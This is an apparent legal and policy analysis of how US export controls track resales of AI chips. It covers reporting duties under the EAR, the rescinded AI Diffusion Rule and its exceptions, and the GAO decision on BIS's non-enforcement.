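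### Bills to extend the limitation period

Congress has been considering the same ten-year limitation period for export controls. In April 2026, two House members introduced H.R. 8202, which would extend the period to ten years for civil and criminal cases (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 later that month (Congress Docket, *H.R. 8202*, 2026). A Senate version followed on 7 August and went to the Banking Committee (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law.

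The proposal could still pass as part of a larger bill. In June, Mackenzie offered the same text as an amendment to another House bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The annual defense bill is another possible route, since Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of one. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and a Senate committee had each approved a version of the 2027 defense bill by mid-October. Companies should check the final law for a ten-year limit.

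A longer limitation period would not automatically lengthen the record-keeping period in § 762.6. If the law changed but BIS kept its current rule, the government could bring a case over an unlawful resale made in June 2029 until June 2039, five years after the companies could have discarded their files. That might hurt an innocent seller more than a guilty one, because the innocent seller would have discarded its best evidence. BIS could close the gap by amending its regulations, as OFAC did.

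### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS lists part 762 among the parts that the November 2026 rule amends, but its summary does not describe the amendment or mention a longer retention period. The change probably concerns the list of other record-keeping provisions in § 762.2(b). In August 2026, that list still included AIA, ACM and LPP, three license exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule. The rescission left ACM in place, so its entry should remain, but the entries for AIA and LPP serve no purpose if BIS removed those exceptions. BIS may also have added entries for the November rule's new duties, such as the reports on sales to US-headquartered companies in the five added countries.

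Companies would still have to keep records of past shipments under an exception if it were removed from the list. The list is only a guide to other sections, and § 762.2(a) separately covers records of any transaction subject to the EAR. A company that shipped chips under AIA in June 2025 should keep the file until at least June 2030.

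## What must be reported to the US government and what need not be

Most resales of chips abroad do not require a company to send BIS information unprompted. At most, the company must keep records in case BIS asks for them. For example, if a German company sells an H100 server to a German-owned company nearby, the sale needs no license, and neither company has to tell BIS about it.

BIS therefore learns about chips through a set of separate channels, most of which cover one kind of transaction or one kind of company.

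| Channel | Who files | When |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic export information | The exporter or a US agent | Before the goods leave the United States |
| License application | Usually the party that wants to ship or sell | Before the transaction |
| Notice under License Exception NAC | The seller | At least 25 days before shipment |
| Report under a license condition | Whoever the license names | When the license says |
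| Foundry report (§ 743.9) | The foundry | Every quarter |
| Report on sales to US-headquartered buyers (§ 743.10) | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | Apparently every month |
| Voluntary disclosure | A company that may have broken the rules | After the event |

### Shipments leaving the United States

Exporters file electronic export information (EEI) through a system run by the Census Bureau and US Customs, which BIS can also use. They must file if the goods under one tariff code are worth more than $2,500, or at any value if the export needs a license. One H100 costs many times that threshold. The deadline is normally 24 hours before loading for a ship and two hours before departure for a plane.

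The filing lists the exporter, the ultimate consignee and the destination country. It also gives the quantity, value and classification of the goods and the license or exception that covers them. The exporter must state whether the consignee is a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller or something else. BIS can therefore see that a Texas company sold 200 servers to a reseller in Germany, but the reseller does not file EEI when it resells them. The form has no field for a chip's serial number.

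Exports to Canada that need no license are also generally exempt from EEI filing if the goods are staying there, so a Texas company could truck 1,000 H100s to a Canadian-owned data center in Toronto without filing anything. The United States uses Canada's import data for its trade statistics instead.

EEI covers only exports from the United States. A server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Japanese buyer requires no EEI filing, even though the shipment is a reexport under the EAR.

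### License applications and the duty to correct them

A license application gives BIS more detail than EEI does. It names the purchaser, any intermediaries, the ultimate consignee and the end users, and describes each item and its intended use. Under the January 2026 policy for China, the exporter must also list certain remote customers. A foreign company can apply for its own reexport or in-country transfer, so a Japanese dealer can apply to ship chips to Malaysia without an American partner.

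For an export from the United States, BIS can compare the shipment planned in the license application with the EEI, which carries the license number. Reexports have no equivalent filing. If BIS licenses the Japanese dealer to ship 100 servers and the dealer ships only 60, BIS may never find out unless a license condition requires a report.

License conditions are the most flexible way to require reports because BIS can write them for a single transaction. BIS could require a data center to confirm that servers have arrived, send a yearly inventory with serial numbers, or give notice before scrapping equipment. These duties bind only the parties to that license, so another data center with identical servers may have no duty to report on them.

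Under § 764.2(g), anyone who has made a statement to BIS must also notify it in writing if the facts or intentions they described later change materially. If a supplier has a license to send servers to a Thai cloud company and learns before delivery that the company plans to hand them to someone else, the supplier must tell BIS immediately.

It is harder to say how long this duty lasts. Suppose the cloud company uses the servers as promised for two years and then decides to sell them. The supplier may have nothing to correct, because its original statement was true. But § 764.2(g) treats statements as continuing in effect and covers changes of intention, so BIS could argue that the supplier must report the planned sale once it learns of it. Reporting it would be wise, since the Thai company probably needs a new license anyway. In a license-free sale between two foreign companies, neither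 has normally told BIS anything, so there is no statement to correct.

### Older reports that stop at the first shipment

An older BIS rule, *Part 743*, requires exporters to report twice a year on certain goods controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls. Section 743.1 expressly excludes reexports. It also has little bearing on AI chips, because 3A090 is a US control rather than a Wassenaar one.

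Section 743.2 is closer to what a chip register would need. It covers some high-performance computers going to the "Computer Tier 3" countries, which include China and Vietnam. By the end of the month after the shipment, the exporter must give BIS the end user's name and address and the computers' model and serial numbers. The section measures performance differently from 3A090, so it does not automatically cover AI servers. A later owner does not have to update the exporter's report.

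License Exception NAC also applies to foreign sellers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security split NAC from ACA, it explained that the notice requirement covers reexports as well as exports.

### Foundry and designer reports

Section 743.9, BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”*, requires a foundry to report when it makes chips for an "authorized" designer if the chips fall under 3A090.a or are presumed to. Authorized designers are those that met BIS's conditions on location and ownership but were not necessarily on its approved list yet.

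The designer gives information about itself and its chips to the foundry, which reports to BIS. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes the reports as quarterly, starting on 31 May 2025. BIS can therefore collect data from a few large foundries rather than from hundreds of designers. According to BIS (2025), one aim was better reporting on newer customers, who may pose a higher risk of diversion.

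The same choice means that § 743.9 gives BIS very little information about the chips most often in the news. For example, TSMC has no duty under this section to report the H100s it delivers to Nvidia. A foundry can leave out shipments to a designer that is both authorized and approved. Nvidia is on the approved list, so TSMC can leave out shipments to Nvidia if Nvidia also counts as authorized, and if it does not, § 743.9 does not apply to its chips.

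If the designer is instead a new Taiwanese company that is authorized but not approved, TSMC has to report the 5,000 chips it makes for that company. If the designer sells them to a server builder in Germany, and the builder sells the servers to a German bank, neither the builder nor the bank has to file anything under § 743.9. The November 2026 rule amended part 743 and narrowed the routes open to some designers, so a foundry should check the current § 743.9 before its next report.

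### Reports on US-headquartered buyers in the five countries

The November 2026 rule created a reporting requirement that can continue to apply as a chip passes through several owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security made reporting a condition of the license exclusion for US-headquartered buyers in the five added countries, and § 743.10 sets out the details.

Whoever sends or sells the chips has to report, according to Morrison Foerster, which describes reporting "by the exporter, reexporter, or transferor". If a Taiwanese manufacturer ships servers to Google's subsidiary in Malaysia, the manufacturer must report, even though it may never have sent BIS anything before and Google's export lawyers deal with the agency constantly. If Google later sends its own servers from Singapore to Malaysia, Google is the reexporter and must report.

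BIS's summary of the rule does not list the data the report must contain, so a seller needs to take the list from § 743.10. To check that a sale qualified, BIS would need at least the buyer, its US parent, the country, and the type and number of chips. A seller that is still setting up its reporting system should also save the delivery date, the end user, the data center's address and the serial numbers. Serial numbers are much easier to record before a server ships than to get from the customer later.

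Including serial numbers would do the most to make these reports useful. Suppose investigators find an H100 in Shanghai, and four sellers have each reported sending 500 H100s to Malaysia. Serial numbers would show BIS which sale to investigate, instead of leaving it with 2,000 candidate chips.

Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, describes a monthly reporting cycle but is inconsistent about when it starts. In one passage the first cycle starts on 1 December 2026, and in another the first deadline falls on that day.

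The difference matters to a seller that used the exclusion in November. If the first reporting cycle starts on 1 December, the seller reports its December sales in January, and it is unclear whether or when it must report sales made between 19 and 30 November. If the first report was already due on 1 December, a company that shipped on 30 November had one day to file. The correct deadline cannot be established from a newsletter for investors, so any seller that has relied on the exclusion since 19 November should check § 743.10 now and, if it has missed a deadline, file late rather than wait for the next month.

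A resale almost certainly needs another report if it also relies on the exclusion. The exclusion applies to transactions, and Morrison Foerster includes transferors among those who report. If Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary sells a server to Amazon's Malaysian subsidiary, Microsoft's subsidiary has to report as the transferor, even if the manufacturer reported the original delivery.

Section 743.10 would not cover other later events. Microsoft's subsidiary needs a license to sell the server to a Malaysian bank, so BIS would learn of that sale from the license application. The subsidiary can move the server to another of its sites in Malaysia without reporting the move, as long as the user and use stay the same. It can also send the server to a German-owned company in Germany without a license, and § 743.10 would not apply because Germany is not one of the five countries.

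That last case is a weakness in the system, because BIS would know that the server had entered Malaysia but not that it had left. BIS's records would still show the server in Kuala Lumpur, while the German company would be free to sell it to another German company. BIS could prevent this by requiring US-headquartered owners to report their holdings each month. "Monthly reporting" could mean that, but because the duty falls on exporters, reexporters and transferors, a monthly list of transactions is a much better reading.

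The seller reports only after delivering the server, so whether the delivery is lawful seems to depend on a report that has not yet been filed. On a strict reading, a seller that never reports has not met the condition for the exclusion and has therefore made an unlicensed sale. On a milder reading, it has broken only the reporting rule, which is itself a violation under § 764.2(i). The strict reading could lead to a much larger fine, because the maximum civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. BIS would be unlikely to seek that much for a report filed two days late, but a company that ignored § 743.10 for a year would have a weak argument for the milder reading.

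### Disclosures, tips and banks

Companies can also report their own violations under § 764.5. For a significant violation, a company normally sends a short first notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account with supporting documents. Disclosure is voluntary and carries risk for the company, but since 2024 BIS has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty.

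Anyone can report someone else's violation to BIS, but no general rule in the EAR requires them to. For example, a distributor that loses an order to a rival it suspects of a violation can send BIS a tip, and so can a former employee of that rival.

US banks have a stricter duty under money-laundering law to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which has worked with BIS on warning signs for export evasion. If a new trading company receives $20 million from China and immediately pays a server dealer, its US bank may have to file a report even though the bank never handles the chips. But a payment between banks in Singapore and Malaysia might not pass through a US bank.

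### One server, five events

A Taiwanese manufacturer builds an H100 server and ships it to a Japanese-owned company in Japan. That company sells it to another Japanese-owned company, which later ships it to a buyer in Malaysia. The buyer sells it within Malaysia, and the last owner scraps it. The table assumes that no company has a parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, that no license exception or restricted end use applies, and that § 743.10 covers individual transactions.

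| Event | What BIS is told if the buyers in Malaysia are Malaysian-owned | What BIS is told if they are US-headquartered |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment from Taiwan to Japan | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sale within Japan | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reexport to Malaysia | A license application before shipment | A § 743.10 report from the Japanese seller |
| Sale within Malaysia | A new license application | A new § 743.10 report from the first buyer |
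| Scrapping | Nothing, unless a license condition requires it | Probably nothing |

BIS first learns of the server when its second owner wants to send it to Malaysia. By then it may be several years old. If the manufacturer had built the server in Texas, BIS would have had an EEI filing for the shipment to Japan, but it still would not have known about the sale between the two Japanese companies.

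If the second Japanese company had sold the server in Germany instead of Malaysia, each sale would have been lawful and BIS might never have received a report about the server.

Scrapping a server leaves BIS's record of it incomplete. If one server is crushed by its owner in 2031 and another is smuggled to China that year, the last entry in BIS's files for both is the sale in Malaysia. If the owner pays a recycler to destroy the chips, there is probably no in-country transfer, because nobody uses them again. But if the recycler removes eight working H100s and sells them to a Malaysian company, that company is a new end user and the sale needs a license. A careful owner would ask for a certificate of destruction that lists the serial numbers.

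### What BIS does not hear about

The EAR impose no general duty to report a resale, move or change of use that needs no license. They also create no standing register of who holds controlled AI chips. BIS can ask a company for its records, but it must first know which company to ask.

The reporting requirements also leave out events other than ordinary resales in Germany or Japan. If a Chinese group buys the shares of a German company that already has 1,000 H100s, and the purchase is not an in-country transfer, nobody has to notify BIS of the new parent. An operator that rents 700 H100s to a company in Beijing is below the threshold in § 744.24, and BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no reporting requirement for operators below it. Owners generally do not have to report stolen chips either. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required additional reports from some companies, but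 BIS never enforced it.

Other governments may know more than BIS does. Customs agencies in Japan and Malaysia receive declarations when servers cross their borders. In July 2025 Malaysia also began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or transship US-origin high-performance AI chips. BIS can see this data only if the other government shares it, and a sale inside one country produces no customs declaration.

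### The argument for reporting resales

Supporters of a wider reporting duty can cite BIS's January 2025 rule for foundries, in which the agency wrote that it had seen persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. BIS also described relying on press and other open-source reports, public comments, industry analysis and other information available to the government. If it received a report of every resale, it would depend less on press reports to decide where to look.

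The Megaspeed case shows how slow the present method can be. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating the company. More than a year later, on 23 November 2026, BIS added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, three of them with "Megaspeed" in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), a Japanese news report. The listing restricts new supplies to those firms from that day, but BIS cannot learn from it where any chips they received earlier are now.

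With a register, BIS could compare a company's purchases with its reported sales and the chips inspectors found in its racks. If the records showed that a company should have 5,000 chips and inspectors found 3,000, the company would have to explain the difference. Under the present rules, BIS may not know how many chips the company should have.

Resale reports can help investigators even when they are false. Smugglers would lie, and the people accused of filling a warehouse with dummy servers would hardly have filed an honest report. But if a company reports selling 500 servers to a Malaysian hospital and the hospital reports no purchase, the mismatch gives BIS a lead it does not have today. False reports would be a bigger problem if only the seller had to report, because BIS would have no second report to compare with the first.

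The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that roughly 70% of the US industry's revenue comes from customers overseas (SIA 2025), so a reporting duty covering foreign sales and resales would affect a large part of its market. The extra work on each sale might be small for an established seller, which should already have the invoice and an ownership chart. The burden would be heavier for a small dealer in Osaka that sells ten used servers a year to Japanese companies and has never needed to read the EAR. Some dealers might respond by refusing to handle American-designed chips.

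**Confidentiality.** A register of AI chips would show how much computing power each company owned and when it was expanding. Rivals would value that information highly, and foreign governments might object to giving it to the United States. The Export Control Reform Act protects license applications from public release, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already removes confidential material from the public copies of comments on its rules. Similar protection for resale reports would address the concern about rivals, but it would not satisfy a German company that sees no reason to tell the US government about a sale to its neighbor, or one whose contract forbids it to name its customers.

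**BIS's capacity.** More reports are useful only if someone examines them. Suppose there are 400,000 AI servers outside the United States and each is resold once every four years. If only sellers had to report, BIS would receive 100,000 reports a year, compared with the roughly 38,000 license applications it handled in fiscal year 2023. Each report would take far less time to process than an application, because software could match serial numbers and flag unusual sales with little human help, but inspecting suspicious buyers' warehouses would still be slow.

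These objections are weaker against a narrow duty than a universal one. BIS could begin with the top tier of chips and exempt small sales, so the dealer in Osaka would have nothing to file. It could also copy the arrangement in § 743.9 and have resellers report to the chipmaker, which would pass the data on every quarter. Chipmakers already deal with many owners over warranties and software. However, a company such as Nvidia would then learn who all its distributors' customers were.

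Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would require controlled chips to include a way to verify their location, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. A location check could detect that a server had moved from Malaysia to China even if its owner didn't report the move. It would help less with a sale inside Germany to a Chinese-owned company, since the server might not move.

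For now, § 743.10 gives BIS new data about American companies in five countries, the buyers that the November 2026 rule treats as least risky. License applications cover the other buyers there, if they apply. But a smuggler who finds Malaysia too closely watched can buy servers in a country where ordinary sales produce no report, and BIS would have no baseline for noticing the change. Bureaucracy Times asks how the government will show that the new rule has made it better at tracking chips. BIS can count the licenses it refuses and the companies it lists, but neither figure measures how many chips are still where their last reported buyer said they would be.

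## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have changed

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce them. If it had, a German company selling one H100 server to a German-owned company in Germany would first have needed a signed certificate from the buyer. A Malaysian company selling the same server to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia would have needed a US license, 18 months before the November 2026 rule began to require one.

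### A license for every change of hands

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a license to export, reexport or transfer the most powerful chips "to or within any destination worldwide". The word "within" extended the requirement to sales inside a single country. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells an H100 server to a German bank, the bank sells it to another German company, and that company ships it to Malaysia. Each step would have needed a license or a license exception. Weaker chips, classified under 3A090.b, stayed under the older test and would have needed no license for the same steps. For the strongest chips, the rule also absorbed the headquarters rule, which later caused confusion over sales to Chinese-owned companies.

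The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) divides the rule's destinations into three groups. BIS would have presumed denial for Macau, Country Group D:5, and companies based there, and presumed approval for a short list of close allies. It would also have presumed approval for a middle tier of all other countries, including Poland and Malaysia, but only until each country had used up an allocation of computing power.

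A reseller would also have had to find its buyer before applying, because BIS required a purchase order or equivalent contract with each application, though the contract could be contingent on BIS's approval. The application would also have had to state the total TPP of the goods. For a Malaysian dealer selling ten servers with eight H100s each, that is 80 chips × 15,824 TPP per chip, or 1,265,920. After BIS issued the license, the dealer would generally have had one year to deliver instead of the usual four.

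Companies could have avoided applying for a license in three main ways: an exception for companies from allied countries, an exception for small quantities, and advance approval of a data center as a "validated end user".

### Sales between companies from allied countries

The first exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), covered 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent each had to be in one of these places or the United States. A Polish bank's office in Frankfurt would not have qualified, because Poland was not on the list.

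Before the first delivery, the seller had to get a certificate from the buyer, defined in the rule as the chips' owner. The buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside the listed countries without BIS's permission. It also had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced AI models. One certificate covered later deliveries from the same seller, but the seller had to state in writing with each shipment that it was using AIA.

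If the German buyer later sold its server to a French bank, the bank would have had to sign its own certificate. The restriction on leaving the allied group would therefore have passed from owner to owner, as long as each followed the rule. Under the present rules, no such restriction passes to the new owner when a server is transferred within Germany without a license.

BIS would still not have been notified of most of these sales. The opening paragraph of eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* requires the seller to submit the certificate to BIS, but a later paragraph limits that requirement to sales to buyers receiving a cumulative TPP of 253,000,000. That is about 15,988 H100s, so a bank buying a single server would have signed a certificate that stayed in the seller's files. The two paragraphs are hard to reconcile, but the later one would probably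 have prevailed because it is more specific.

### The exception for small quantities

License Exception Low Processing Performance, or LPP, allowed a company to receive a limited amount of computing power from abroad each calendar year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* sets the limit at 26,900,000 TPP. In H100s:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,699.95 chips.

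A buyer could therefore have received at most 1,699 H100s a year, because one more would have exceeded the limit by 800 TPP. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, rounds this to "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs". The limit applied to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply it by buying through several subsidiaries. Deliveries from all suppliers counted toward the same limit.

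LPP required more reporting than AIA. The buyer had to certify that it had not already reached its yearly limit, and the seller had to email a copy of the certification to BIS within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to notify BIS before a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 202 H100s. A buyer that reached its limit had to report that to BIS. A Japanese dealer selling one used server to a company in Poland would have had to send BIS the buyer's certification, which nobody has to do today.

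The exception did not cover in-country transfers. A university in Kuala Lumpur could have received a server from Japan without a license, but it would have needed a license to get an identical server from a university across the street. This difference is hard to justify by the risk of diversion, since the second server was already in Malaysia. BIS could have avoided this by counting local purchases toward the same yearly limit.

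The drafting had other problems. The list of eligible products left out 5A002.z, the entry for many servers that encrypt data, although the buyer's certificate mentioned it. Exception LPP was supposed to be available everywhere except Macau and D:5 countries, but § 740.2, which restricts license exceptions for AI chips going to D:1 and D:4 countries, did not list it among the exceptions allowed. A Japanese dealer shipping to Vietnam, which is in D:1, could not have been sure which section to follow.

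This conflict matters to the White House's claim that LPP would improve on the existing rules. A Vietnamese buyer already needed a license for a single H100, so LPP would have helped that buyer if the exception applied in Vietnam. Buyers in Poland and Malaysia had needed no license before the rule, so for them LPP would only have restored part of the license-free access that the rule removed.

### How resales would have used up a country's allocation

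Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The same calculation gives:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,924 H100s.

After that, BIS would have denied further applications. The United States could have raised a country's allocation to as much as double, or about 99,848 H100s, if that country's government gave assurances about how it would protect the chips. The rule included a list for such countries, but the list was empty.

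A reexport would have counted against a country's allocation, as a direct export would. If a German company had sold 2,000 used H100s to a company in Poland under a license, the sale would have used 31,648,000 TPP, or about 4%, of Poland's allocation. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says that counting of exports and reexports began on 1 January 2025. BIS set up an online dashboard for the totals and last updated it on the day it published the rule.

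Shipments to approved data centers had separate limits, and the White House said that orders within the LPP limit would not count.

It is less clear how BIS would have treated a resale inside a country. Under the rule, BIS would have added up the computing power of chips "licensed to each destination". Read literally, this means that if a Malaysian company imported 1,000 H100s under one license and sold them locally under another, the same chips would have counted twice against the country's allocation. But the rule also described the allocation as a "cumulative installed base", and a local sale does not increase the number of chips in the country. Counting the chips once makes more sense, but BIS would have had to match each local sale to the original delivery, and the regulations did not require the serial numbers that would have made this possible.

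The rule also had no provision for restoring a country's allocation when chips left. If 5,000 licensed H100s went from Malaysia to Germany, BIS's total for Malaysia would apparently have stayed the same. Over several years, a country that reexported many used servers could have reached its limit while holding far fewer chips than the limit allowed.

### The data center program of October 2024

BIS had already set up a way to approve data centers in advance. Under the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a data center in a country where AI chips needed a license could become a validated end user, unless the country was in Country Group D:5. Suppliers could then send it chips without applying for a license each time.

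Approval made it easier for a data center to receive chips but not to pass them on. The data center could transfer them within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and it needed separate authorization to reexport them to anyone else. An approved operator in Kazakhstan, for example, could have moved servers between two of its approved buildings there but could not have sold them to a local bank without a license.

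The program also required much more reporting than an ordinary license-free purchase. Every six months, the data center had to report to BIS which chips it held, when they arrived, who received them, how it was using its computing power, and who its customers were. Suppliers that reexported chips to it also had to report twice a year. US officials could inspect the site, and the host country's government had to give assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely.

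### Universal and national validated end users

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the validated end user program to many more countries and divided it into two kinds of approval. A universal validated end user could operate in many countries under one approval, while a national one needed a separate approval for each country.

| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies | Companies based anywhere except Macau and D:5 |
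| Limit on chips | At most 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the allied group and 7% in any one country there | The equivalent of 40,002 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to 320,020 in 2027 |
| Moving chips abroad | To its own approved sites, with 60 days' notice to BIS | Only to its own approved sites in another country, unless BIS authorized the move separately |
| Customer list for BIS | Not required | Every six months |

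American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

These limits would have affected later moves as well as first deliveries. A German cloud company with 100,000 H100s could have had up to 7,000 of them in Malaysia. If it then sold 10,000 of its chips in Germany, the 7,000 in Malaysia would have made up about 7.8% of its remaining chips. The rule restricted transferring or installing chips above the limit, so the company probably could have left the 7,000 there. But it could not have sent any more to Malaysia until its total rose above 100,000.

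Selling used chips would have been the hard part for a national validated end user. Resold chips stopped counting toward the company's own limit, but the company and its buyer still needed authorization for the sale. Suppose an operator in Malaysia replaced 60,000 H100s in 2027 and wanted to sell them to Malaysian companies. Those chips had entered the country outside its allocation, but licensing their sale to ordinary buyers would have exceeded Malaysia's entire allocation of 49,924 H100s. The operator could have sold them much more easily to German-owned companies in Germany under AIA.

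**Security.** Both kinds of validated end user had to meet federal security standards for sensitive government data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed guards around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Companies also had to check staff for past work with the governments and armed forces of D:5 countries, and report most ownership stakes held by companies based there. The deadline for the main technical and personnel requirements was 15 January 2026.

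**Custody.** Approved companies would have had to track chips in transit, check them on arrival, and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. They would also have had to use disposal procedures that an outsider could verify. For example, an owner that paid a recycler to destroy its H100s would have needed evidence that the recycler had done so.

An applicant for national status had to show how it would check that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to travel between a chip and a secure server nearby. A chip moved to Shanghai could not respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur as quickly as a chip in Kuala Lumpur could.

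**Reporting.** The rule required companies to give BIS a twice-yearly account of the chips in each facility, including any they had lost, moved or resold. An inventory was due under section 748.15 by 15 January and 15 July, and the full account was due under the more detailed guidelines by 1 February and 1 August, so a company could have ended up filing two overlapping reports within about two weeks. These accounts were the closest thing in the rule to a register of chips. They would have covered large approved data centers, but not a bank or university that bought a used server from one of them.

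### Three resales and moves compared

The table compares the rules for H100 servers that are subject to the EAR. It assumes that no company has a parent in Macau or D:5, that the seller in the first two rows has only a few servers to sell, and that no other restriction or exception applies.

| Event | Before January 2025 | Planned under the AI Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
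| Resale within Germany between German-owned companies | No license | No license if the buyer signed an AIA certificate | No license |
| Resale within Malaysia between Malaysian-owned companies | No license | License | License |
| German company moves its own servers from Germany to its site in Malaysia | No license | No license within the yearly LPP limit or with universal validated status; otherwise a license | License |

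In Germany, the rule would mainly have added paperwork. The resale within Malaysia would have changed far more, because neither AIA nor LPP covered it. Validated status would probably not have helped either, since the rule generally limited transfers under that status to sites of the same company.

LPP required the shipper to get a certificate from the company that owned the chips. In the move from Germany to Malaysia, the German company was both shipper and owner. Read literally, LPP would have required it to certify to itself that it would not misuse its own servers, and then to send BIS a copy of the certificate.

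For a small buyer in Malaysia, the present rule is probably stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian hospital could have imported up to 1,699 H100s a year without a license. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule describes no exception for small quantities, so the hospital now needs a license for even one. The present rule is looser for buyers with an American parent company, which can now buy within Malaysia without a license if the seller files a § 743.10 report.

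The comparison also depends on the middle-tier country. A resale between two Polish companies needed no license before 2025, would have needed one under the AI Diffusion Rule, and needs none today. A resale between two Vietnamese companies needed a license throughout, because Vietnam was already in Country Group D:1.

### Non-enforcement and the GAO decision

In its May 2025 announcement, BIS also promised to rescind and replace the rule. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule.

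The question mattered because, under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a new rule cannot take effect until the agency has sent it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO. Congress can then use a special procedure to reject it. Commerce had not treated its press release as such a rule.

In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, a decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet final, because the department had not taken the formal steps to complete it. But GAO found that the announced decision not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

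Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. It compared the announcement to a Justice Department memo on prosecuting illegal border crossings, which GAO had not treated as a rule subject to review. GAO answered that the memo had left people's legal duties unchanged, while Commerce had set aside licensing and reporting duties for an entire industry.

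This distinction is weaker than GAO suggests. GAO wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, so the legal duties had not changed in either case. The better reason for GAO's conclusion is that Commerce had promised never to apply the rule to anyone, rather than deciding which cases to pursue first. Commerce had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which a purely internal decision would be unlikely to have.

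GAO's decision did not restart enforcement, because the office cannot order an agency to enforce a rule. But the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still in effect and that no legally valid action had exempted anyone from complying. A German company that sold an H100 to its neighbor in January 2026 without an AIA certificate had therefore technically made an unlicensed transfer.

The risk of a penalty for that sale is very small. BIS would have to punish a company for relying on BIS's own public announcement, and a court would be unlikely to accept that. But the five-year limitation period is still running, and repealing a rule does not automatically excuse earlier violations. A careful seller would keep a copy of the May 2025 announcement with its records of the sale.

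### The rescission and what survived it

When the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it also ended a control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

Morrison Foerster names License Exception ACM and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule as parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that survived. The firm says BIS removed several other license exceptions, which almost certainly include AIA and LPP.

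The one-year limit on licenses also seems to still be in effect, perhaps by accident. The AI Diffusion Rule put it in part 750, which is not among the ten parts that the November 2026 rule amends. The limit applies to items listed in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which BIS has now rewritten to cover Malaysia and the other four added countries. A Japanese dealer licensed to send H100s to Malaysia can therefore probably expect to have one year to ship them, not four, and can confirm this from the date on the license.

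The status of the data center program is less certain. The October 2024 version came from a separate rule, so removing the AI Diffusion Rule's changes should restore it. If BIS did restore it, a data center in Malaysia may now be able to apply, because the program was open to countries outside D:5 where these chips need a license. BIS's summary does not include this information, so an operator would have to check the amended § 748.15.

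### The argument over controlling every resale

BIS wanted the rule to limit where large amounts of computing power could build up. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which contains the rule and its preamble, BIS warned that more capable AI models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. It also expected large economic benefits from these models if trusted companies ran them under secure conditions.

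That goal explains why the rule had to cover resales. If BIS had limited only direct deliveries to Malaysia, a Malaysian buyer could have bought the same chips from a dealer in Germany. Smugglers could also have avoided a requirement that named particular countries by moving their business to an unlisted country. The alleged smuggling through Malaysia and Thailand gives this argument some support.

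Smugglers lie to their suppliers, and much of the AI Diffusion Rule depended on what buyers said about themselves. The clearest example is LPP, under which thirty shell companies that hid their common owner could each have claimed a separate allowance. Together they could have received 50,970 H100s in one year, more than a middle-tier country's allocation for three years. BIS would have received copies of all 30 certificates and might have noticed a pattern, but only if someone had looked into who owned the companies.

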